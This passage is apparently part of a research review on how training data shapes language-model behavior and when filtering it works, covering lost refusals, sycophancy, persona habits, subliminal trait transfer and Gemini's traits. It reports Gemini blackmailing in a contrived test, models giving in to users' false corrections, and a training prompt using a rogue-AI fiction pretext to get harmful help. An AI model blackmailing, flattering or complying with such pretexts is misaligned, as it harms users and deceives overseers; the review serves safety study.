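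| Delete every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in grade-school math |

Deleting 8% of the pairs at random would remove only about 8% of the pairs responsible, so the 63% reduction must come mainly from the ranking. Swapping probably works better than deletion because a swapped pair teaches the model to refuse, while deleting a pair only stops it from teaching compliance. But some of the swapped pairs must teach the model to refuse harmless vulgarity, which may be why over-refusal rose. Goodfire reports in the main text that deletion did no harm on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, but the appendix shows a slight increase in over-refusal for both methods.

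With 30,000 deletions, the probe did better than both a gradient method adapted from *LESS* and a judge, GPT-5-mini, that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. At the smallest number of deletions, both did better than the probe. A developer who can delete only a few examples might therefore choose a different method from one who can delete 8% of the data. Asking the judge to consider formatting instructions as well as toxicity did not significantly improve its results.

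Scoring the dataset cost $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge, but the $30 doesn't include the cost of building the probe. For each of the 8,000 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, from the model before DPO and again after it. GPT-5-mini graded all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the 756,000 responses the judge graded to rank the training data. A smaller search might have been enough, but each new behavior needs its own probe, and the tenfold saving applies only once that probe exists.

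The 84% reduction from dropping source models is hard to compare with the other reductions. If all 20 models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, several times more than the other two changes affected. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing which models to drop. Each picked a different set, and 84% is the result for the best one. That set came from a variant of the probe that compares each training pair with all 150 behavior vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. Still, a developer generating new data would find it much easier to stop using a source model than to review thousands of individual responses.

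### A small amount of harm in OpenAssistant

Kowal and colleagues tested their methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and rated. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 7B model on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

They then ranked the conversations by their predicted contribution to the evil trait and fine-tuned new models on only the safest ones. The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data scored 67 for instruction following, the same as a model trained on the full dataset, and 0.8 for evil. The filter thus prevented about five-sixths of the increase in the evil score.

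However, without filtering, the evil score rose by only 1.8 points out of 100, which could come from about one strongly evil answer in 50. Keeping only 5% of the data also makes the result hard to interpret. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on any small subset might have stayed close to the original 0.5. Checking this requires a comparison with a random 5%, but Kowal and colleagues give no score for one when they discuss the result. The model trained on the filtered 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, but this may mostly show that a base model needs few examples to learn to follow instructions. For a dataset that is 2% to 3% toxic, deleting the worst 5% would be a more natural use of the filter than keeping the best 5%.

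The vector filter's success here fits the results with planted data, where it worked best when the harmful training text resembled the test. Toxic messages in OpenAssistant and evil answers are both openly hostile. The base model also had almost none of the trait, so it mattered little that the vector filter doesn't subtract the model's own answer.

### Persona vectors on real conversations

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also tried projection difference on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, they fine-tuned separate models on high-scoring, randomly chosen and low-scoring examples. The high-scoring examples strengthened the trait more than the random ones did, and the low-scoring examples usually weakened it.

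They then had a judge model remove the examples that openly showed the trait, and repeated the test. The remaining high-scoring examples still tended to strengthen the trait, though some looked unrelated to it. Romantic and sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague requests scored high for hallucination. For instance, a user might ask the assistant to continue a story it has never seen, and the assistant makes one up instead of asking which story the user means.

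This is some of the best evidence that activations can reveal effects that a judge misses. A judge that looks for false statements is unlikely to flag an invented story, even though training on the story rewards making things up. The experiment compared extreme subsets, though, so removing the high-scoring examples from a large mixture should have a smaller effect. A judge told to look for answers to vague requests might also have found these examples.

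### Harmless instructions that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two popular instruction datasets, Alpaca (written by a language model) and Dolly (written by Databricks employees). After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but its activations on harmful requests had moved toward compliance. The model could apparently still recognize harmful requests but had become more inclined to answer them.

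Their filter uses a compliance direction. They extracted it much like a persona vector, using 100 harmful prompts that each had one answer that complies and one that refuses. They computed the direction at the layer where the difference between complying and refusing accounted for the largest share of the variation along that direction. This was layer 14 for the two Llama models and layer 19 for Qwen2.5.

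Each training example's score approximates its projection difference along this direction. Generating the original model's own response to every prompt is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. That activation approximates the model's tendency to comply before it has written anything.

To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on small subsets of Dolly and measured how often it gave harmful answers to DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests. The original model did so 12.75% of the time. Training on 1,000 random examples raised the rate to 37%, and training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised it to 91%. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 2%.

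Llama Guard, which reads the text, was nearly as good as Zhang and colleagues' score at finding the riskiest examples. Training on its top 1,000 gave a rate of 82.5%. It was much worse than their score at finding safe examples, and training on the 1,000 it rated safest still raised the rate to 66.75%. A classifier for harmful content has little basis for ranking thousands of harmless answers.

Their more realistic test started from 10,000 examples and removed the highest-scoring fifth. These are the rates of harmful answers on DirectHarm4:

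| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After training on all 10,000 | After removing the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

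Filtering helped in every case, but only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca came close to its original safety. All the models trained on Dolly still gave harmful answers about half the time or more. If each harmless example pushes a model slightly toward compliance, the four-fifths of the data left after filtering can cause most of the loss in safety. Adding examples of refusal might help more than deleting a larger share of the data.

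Zhang and colleagues do not report results for removing a random fifth of the data, and the amount of data affects harmfulness unpredictably. Llama 3 became more harmful after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples (36.75%) than on 10,000 (23.75%). The other methods they tested provide a partial control. Removing the fifth chosen by GradSafe, a gradient method, lowered Llama 3.1's rate on Alpaca only from 61.75% to 58.25%, so deleting a fifth of the data is not enough by itself to produce the drop to 32.50%.

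The riskiest examples also tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. Training on short factual answers might make a model less harmful partly by making it curt, so the very low rates after training on the safest 1,000 examples don't necessarily mean the model became better at judging requests.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

All these methods start from a behavior someone has already noticed or named. Goodfire also looked for unknown behaviors by computing a behavior difference vector for each of many random test prompts and grouping the prompts and training pairs that matched. In one group, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this search alone would have led them to the weakness involving formatting instructions.

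In June 2026, Goodfire presented a more systematic version, *Predictive Data Debugging*. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They worked mainly with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already completed SFT and with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI made for Olmo 3.

They ran both responses of every pair through the model and used an SAE to record which latents were active. Single latents are often too narrow to describe a behavior, so they combined latents that tend to activate together into clusters. They also sorted the pairs into groups with similar content. For each group and each cluster, they calculated

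Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it),

where u is how much more often the cluster's latents appear in the accepted response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside the group matters because accepted responses may be longer and so activate more latents of every kind.

Suppose one group consists of harmful requests framed as fiction, and the cluster represents refusal. If refusal appears in 20% of the accepted responses and 70% of the rejected ones, u averages −0.5 inside the group. If u averages 0.02 elsewhere, Δ is −0.52, so DPO should make the model refuse such requests less often.

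To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and measured how the clusters' activity changed in the model's answers to Dolci prompts. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² of 0.9). A second version, which looked for changes specific to certain kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of its prompt groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to detect.

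An R² of 0.9 is less remarkable than it sounds because DPO is designed to make a model's answers more like the accepted responses, and the test used prompts from the training data and measured the same SAE clusters that produced the predictions. The result shows that the method accurately summarizes a preference dataset, but not that it would predict a surprising generalization, such as a model becoming evil after training on bad car advice. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the data could only guess what a model will learn from it, but the main experiments don't test this.

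In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels support the general idea with a different measure. They found that Olmo 3 7B's safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. They predicted the changes in its values from activation differences on the DPO data, without training a model, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

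### What Goodfire found in Dolci, and what it could fix

The most serious problem was again a loss of refusals. DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Some of the preference pairs responsible used fiction as a pretext. For example, one prompt cast the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asked it to find a drug dealer. The accepted response played along, and the rejected one refused. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the regression to such examples.

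Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of preventing this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was to filter the data. Another, reward shaping, keeps all the data but changes the training objective, replacing the reward r with

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at most prevent the data from teaching a behavior, while a larger λ can push the model in the opposite direction. That makes reward shaping more powerful, but it also carries the risks of training directly against an internal measure.

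Filtering worked better on formatting. After DPO, the model used more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and dashes. Masking the tokens associated with one of these styles was among the best ways to return the model to its earlier formatting with little loss of ability. But filtering with a linear probe for one style usually reduced the others too, apparently because the probe had learned to detect elaborate formatting in general. Filtering with SAE latents was more specific but removed less of the target style.

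The more specific behaviors were harder to change. Given nonsensical theories about physics, the model after DPO praised the user instead of correcting the mistakes, although its general level of sycophancy had barely changed. When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, it gave more links, nearly all of them made up. It also became better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from. One cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. For each behavior, Bhalla and colleagues report the best result from any of their methods. The behaviors declined on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant, and it was partial.

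### When filtering is likely to work

The fish stories are a useful case because they were easy to recognize. Bhalla and colleagues removed them from the DPO data by searching for patterns in the text, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. The model had already learned to write them, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other fan fiction in the DPO data was enough to elicit this behavior.

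The successful filters mostly targeted behaviors that were absent or weak before the filtered training stage, so they only had to preserve what the earlier model already did. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests that included a word limit until DPO, Qwen2 had almost no evil tendencies before training on OpenAssistant, and the chat models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments started with fairly reliable refusals.

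Filtering also worked better when a limited group of examples caused much of the harm. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that changing the data works mainly when researchers can trace a behavior to specific examples. They saw the same pattern in a test where they rewrote 5% of the data to show a chosen trait. Filtering individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness and formality than for a habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on a few words. Dolly may be an intermediate case, with some examples much more harmful than others but enough harm in the rest that removing only a fifth of the examples doesn't work.

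Most of the clearest successes also concern one behavior, whether a model complies with or refuses a harmful request. This behavior may be unusually easy to filter. Compliant answers and refusals to the same prompt are very different, so it is easy to find a direction that separates them, and even a little fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses. Rosser and Lee had much less success with behaviors such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid.

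A developer can check some of this before a second training run by testing the earlier checkpoint to see whether the model already had the behavior, and by reading the highest-scoring examples to see whether they share anything that could plausibly teach it. If the model already had the behavior, the developer should first look at the data from an earlier stage.

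## Ordinary fine-tuning data where filtering did little

Filtering is much less effective when a behavior doesn't depend on a particular group of training examples. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven common chatbot habits from a version of OLMo 3 7B by deleting the examples that seemed most responsible, and succeeded with only one. The same methods had found most of the reckless advice planted in their test, so faulty methods probably don't explain the failures.

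### Seven chatbot habits

Rosser and Lee trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the mid-trained model, using about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning version. They then looked for behaviors that had become stronger. The trained model used more bold text, presented both sides of arguments, and brought up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. Its answers leaned more liberal and were friendlier to the Chinese government. It told upset users that their feelings were valid, and it refused harmful requests while trying to redirect the user.

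For each behavior, they ranked all the examples with a probe, an activation method, EK-FAC and a judge model. They removed the top 10%, or in a second round the top 25%, and retrained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the retrained model's answers to 100 questions designed to bring out the behavior.

For every behavior except refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. A model trained on data filtered with one probe made fewer references to ethical frameworks, but probably only because the training run had failed to produce a chatbot. The model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviors too. Measuring only the target behavior would have made the filter look precise.

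The researchers tested one combination further, using the judge's ranking to remove more and more of the data behind the habit of presenting both sides. The habit weakened as the dataset shrank, but never more than it did with random deletion, so the weakening came from the reduced amount of training and apparently not from the choice of examples.

### Rare phrases and bold text

The habit of validating feelings should have been easy to filter out because few examples resemble it. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 of the 25,000, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". About 300 contain the word "feeling". Yet after Rosser and Lee deleted the 2,500 highest-ranked examples, the model was no less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Deleting those 300 with a keyword search would be a cleaner test because it would guarantee that they were gone.

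The judge's instructions may partly explain why filtering did little. The judge was told to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deferring to the user or avoiding disagreement, which have little to do with bold text or liberal opinions. But with nearly the same instructions, the judge found 97% of the reckless financial advice, and the probe and EK-FAC didn't use the instructions.

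In the experiment with bold text, which involved no ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the double asterisks that mark bold from the training data. The retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers. This must be partly because the model had learned to use bold before SFT, since the mid-training data already included Tulu 3, a large instruction dataset. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-trained model used less bold than the model trained on the stripped data. Perhaps the training answers kept other formatting, such as headings and lists, that the model already associated with bold.

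Bhalla and colleagues had more success masking formatting tokens during DPO, where they only had to stop a habit from growing.

### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-trained model on a single kind of data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. Every behavior except refusal still became more common, though bold text and validation of feelings increased less than with the full mixture.

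Programming exercises contain few upset users and little politics. If training on them makes a model more liberal and more inclined to present both sides, searching for liberal or balanced answers won't find the cause. Deleting those answers from the full mixture would leave in thousands of coding examples that have the same effect.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reported an earlier sign of this. Base models fine-tuned on one narrow task, such as writing poems or solving grade-school math problems, began to follow other kinds of instructions too. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a general ability that the models mostly had already.

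### Why refusal was the exception

Refusal was an exception in every test. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it, most effectively when the probe or the judge ranked them, and training on code alone did not increase it. When Rosser and Lee added the top quarter of the examples, ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding data, the model began to refuse again, more often than the model trained without the top 10%. Much of the full mixture's effect on refusal therefore depends on these examples, and adding them can produce refusal in a model that would otherwise lack it.

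Refusals are probably easy to filter because they are rare and differ sharply from everything else in the data. Google DeepMind compared Gemini's answers with those in Olmo's data on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, and at least one of the two answers was a refusal for only 210 prompts, about 2%. A filter that removes 10% of the data could therefore delete nearly all the refusals. Ordinary coding exercises would not replace them, since they show a model doing what the user asked.

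This makes filtering by topic riskier, because training examples of refusals also contain the harmful requests being refused. Because so few examples teach refusal, deleting them by mistake could make a model less safe. This is an inference, since Rosser and Lee removed refusals deliberately and did not test a filter for harmful topics. A developer can reduce the risk by scoring the assistant's response separately from the user's request and by counting the refusals among the flagged examples before deleting anything.

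### Habits that belong to a persona

Rosser and Lee think that most of the other behaviors were already present after mid-training and that SFT only brought them out. This fits the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If presenting both sides is part of how that character talks, any example that makes the model act more like an assistant also makes it present both sides more often. All examples would then contribute about equally to the habit, so no ranking could do much better than chance.

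Several of their checks support this. The mid-trained model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the LoRA training. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its behavior moved toward that of the trained model. This closed the whole gap for some behaviors, but a reasonable gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the three behaviors that training on code had brought out least.

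In another check, they cut off the officially released model's answers just before the behavior appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. For most behaviors, the two models' continuations were similar. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so SFT seems to have taught those two.

The researchers also repeated parts of the work with a version of OLMo from before mid-training, which could barely act as an assistant. After four times as much training, it behaved like one and showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings when 10% of the data was removed. This is consistent with mid-training having created much of the persona, but the researchers tested only two behaviors.

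The persona explanation still does not easily account for the habit of validating feelings. Rosser and Lee's checks indicated that the mid-trained model learned this habit from SFT, yet filtering the SFT data did not remove it. The habit may come from many mildly sympathetic answers that none of the methods ranked highly, or from a general friendliness learned from the whole dataset.

### Gemini's inherited traits

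Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who supervised Rosser and Lee's project, studied the same problem in a much more capable model at Google DeepMind. They had a good reason to look at SFT data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning, with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating at programming tasks and a sample of real user prompts. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

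If SFT is responsible for most of a model's safety-related behavior, filtering the SFT data ought to be an effective way to change it. In practice, Google DeepMind found that it often worked surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: it doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarizing documents from that year.
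- Blackmail: it blackmails someone in a highly contrived test that gives it the opportunity.

To find the source of these traits, the researchers compared Gemini's training with Olmo 3's. They took 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts and collected several sets of answers to them. The original answers came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and new ones came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately. The models that wrote the answers are called teachers, and Flash, which learned from them, is the student.

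The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely did not when trained on the original Olmo answers to the same prompts. Negative emotion, by contrast, was weaker with Olmo's prompts than with Gemini's own, whichever model wrote the answers.

### Switching the teacher or dropping the prompts

Next, Google DeepMind looked for the answers responsible for each behavior. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. When the researchers used Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest, date confusion disappeared. When they used Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest, it came back. Blackmail also disappeared and came back when they made the same swaps with 540 prompts that led at least one of the models to roleplay.

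The researchers had identified a small group of prompts that controlled the trait, but dropping those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on either trait. This is the clearest evidence that filtering can fail even when the relevant examples have been found.

Replacement probably worked better than deletion because it taught the student an alternative, as with Epifano's corrected medical answers and Goodfire's swapped preference labels. Deleting the dated prompts leaves the student with no examples of how to treat a date, so it generalizes from the other Gemini answers. Replacement gives it hundreds of examples of an assistant that accepts the date.

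Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations for why filters fail, and their experiments rule out some of them for date confusion and blackmail:

| Explanation | Why deleting examples would fail | Evidence from date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | Milder examples of the trait remain in the data | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers pass on the teacher's traits | Evidence against it, but weaker than it first seemed |
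| Persona from pretraining | The data tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adds what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behave differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still imply an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| Underspecification | No prompt covers the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause, because changing only the answers changed the traits |
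| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait, however good the answers | Not the main cause, for the same reason |
| Fixed in pretraining | No fine-tuning data could remove the trait | Ruled out, because Olmo's answers largely removed it |

The blackmail results are harder to interpret than the results on dates. Nearly every group of Gemini answers added to the Olmo data made blackmail more common, including the answers to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models refused. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that many kinds of its answers pass on this tendency. Olmo is also a poor comparison because it almost never notices the opportunity for blackmail.

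### Subliminal learning

A teacher can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
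2. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often named cats, even though it had trained only on numbers. The data never mentions the trait, so a judge model or other content-based filter looking for mentions of it would pass every example.

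The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from these by a small shift Δ that makes its outputs favor cats. On any text, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject therefore moves its parameters toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. If the two models start from different parameters, their derivatives differ and the argument no longer holds.

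Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the same process in terms of activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. Training on those numbers gives the student a similar shift, which also makes it prefer cats. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student gained almost no preference for cats. How such a direction affects the numbers depends largely on the model. For example, adding OLMo's own cat direction did not help OLMo predict numbers written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats.

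### Is a shared starting point necessary?

Evidence from October 2026 suggests that shared initialization makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small base models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, that differ in known ways. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control student, and measured the increase in those cases:

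| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

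The increases between different models are small, and they count only the students that beat every control, so the average across all students is even lower. The strongest cases in Pythia also tended to come after long training that made the students somewhat worse at ordinary text. Transfer depended less on a shared model when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token rather than from sampled numbers. This method, called on-policy distillation, is increasingly common in post-training.

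Other experiments have found no transfer between different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on these answers made a Qwen student better at counting letters, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size and vanished with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't required in every model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt. A Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

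Google DeepMind argued against subliminal learning as the explanation for Gemini's traits, partly because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, have different initializations. That argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found some transfer between different models. But the transfer they found was mostly weak, while the Gemini student blackmailed more often than its teacher. It is also hard to see why unrelated traces of a teacher would depend so much on the prompts that mention dates.

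### Can internal scores find subliminal data?

Gradient scores don't depend on a text's meaning, so in principle they could identify the numbers that make a model love dogs when it is trained on them. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families and three animals for each.

The usefulness of EK-FAC's rankings varied by model and animal. For Qwen and dogs, training on the highest-ranked 30% of examples had as much effect as training on all of them, and removing the highest-ranked examples quickly reduced the preference for dogs. The ranking was much less useful for Qwen and elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, the largest of the three models, scores for whole examples were nearly useless for every animal except dogs. The researchers found no consistent reason for these differences.

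Scoring single tokens was more reliable than scoring whole examples. Earlier work had traced much of the effect to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favorite animals would write different numbers. These make up about a tenth of the data and are scattered over many examples, so averaging the scores over an example can hide them. Weckbecker and colleagues trained separate students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenth of the tokens. With EK-FAC, the two students differed by 25% to 130% of the full effect of fine-tuning, while plain gradient similarity did much worse.

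Selecting the divergence tokens directly usually worked even better, but it requires comparing the teacher with several others that have different preferences. A developer who doesn't know which trait is spreading has no obvious way to build those teachers. EK-FAC also requires knowing the trait, because its target is a set of answers that mention the animal.

### Flattery from neutral preference data

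The way OLMo 3 7B learned to give in to users may be the closest thing to subliminal learning in a real training pipeline. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions, then challenged their correct answers with remarks like "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

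The activation method that had cut OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests by 63% did not reduce sycophancy, even when the researchers used it to remove up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs. They searched the data for sycophantic examples and found essentially none. Only 11 conversations included a user correcting a fact, and those corrections were reasonable. When just one response in a pair accepted a user's false assumption, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so the labels, if anything, discouraged agreeing with false claims.

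The cause was the choice of teachers. For nearly half the pairs, the large Qwen3-32B had written the accepted response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. What DPO taught was therefore the difference between the two models. In theory, the reward that best explains such labels for a response y is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two teachers assign to y. Every pair contains a little information about this ratio, even when the subject is cooking.

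Blank and colleagues tested this by training students on responses from 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. With the original teachers, the student gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses reduced this to 0.6%, far below the student's rate before training.

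Filtering was unlikely to work here because about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could have deleted 70% of the data at random without changing the result. Choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or drawing responses from a large pool of models, should work better. The Tülu 3 dataset used such a pool, and DPO on it slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers regenerated the dataset's responses with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

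### Why some behaviors can be filtered and others can't

No single explanation covers all these failures. OLMo's tendency to present both sides seems to have existed before SFT, so the persona explanation fits it best. Its sycophancy grew during DPO and varied with the choice of teachers, so it came from the data but was spread across nearly all of it. Gemini's date confusion is an intermediate case, because a small group of prompts could prevent it but the remaining data was enough to cause it.

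The successful filters targeted behaviors caused by a more concentrated set of training examples. Those behaviors can still be broad. Emergent misalignment, for example, affects many kinds of responses but comes from an identifiable group of bad answers. The number of other examples that would produce the same behavior matters more than how broad the behavior is.

A habit that depends on a few words should be among the easiest to filter out, but companies rarely test filters separately from other changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant for a "nerdy" personality. The habit spread to other conversations, and many examples of it appeared in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words at the same time, so nobody knows how much the filter helped.

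The negative results also have limits. Rosser and Lee used a small LoRA run on a hundredth of the data, and the resulting model acted as an assistant only about half the time, compared with 98% for the official model. Models that acted less like assistants also tended to show fewer of the habits, which makes small differences between filters hard to interpret. Full SFT on all the data might teach more new behavior and so give a filter more to remove. But the small setup is less likely to fully explain the negative results, because the Gemini and sycophancy experiments used more realistic training and had similar problems.

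Rosser and Lee's training on code suggests that, before building a filter, developers could train a model on a part of the data unrelated to the unwanted behavior. If the behavior appears anyway, deleting the examples that display it will probably not help, and changing the teacher or adding examples of better behavior would make more sense. If it doesn't appear, as with refusal, a filter is more likely to work.

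## A pretraining filter built from model activations

The fine-tuning filters mostly targeted behaviors, but a pretraining filter can target a whole subject, such as how to make a nerve agent. A model that never learned the subject can't explain it, even to a user who gets past its refusals. Rathi and Radford built such a filter from a model's activations and trained new models on the filtered text.

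### What developers disclose

Filtering pretraining data for safety is an established practice. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from GovAI, lists it as one of five current safeguards. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also lists it as a common safeguard.

Developers disclose much less about how their filters work. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, its own research on filtering, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI noted that some developers had reported safety filtering but none had described their methods. A more recent example is Reflection's Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that automated filters removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with unnecessary personal data. Reflection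 doesn't explain how these filters decide what to remove, and it leaves detection of individual harms to future models.

Most public methods judge the text itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, describes filters as typically combining simple rules, such as keyword lists and blocked websites, with trained classifiers. Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered whole documents in several stages, using less than 1% of the training compute. This is a small sample, so some developers may already use activations without saying so.

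Any neural text classifier computes activations, so activation-based filters are less distinct from other neural classifiers than they sound. Rathi and Radford's filter differs in that its training labels come from SAE latents and it classifies each token separately.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medical knowledge was also hard to measure at this scale, because their largest model did poorly on medical tests even without filtering when trained on ordinary web text. They therefore switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

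They based their definition of medicine mainly on the topics in the exams they planned to use. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology. It excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy, cosmetic surgery, and any biochemistry or genetics without a medical purpose.

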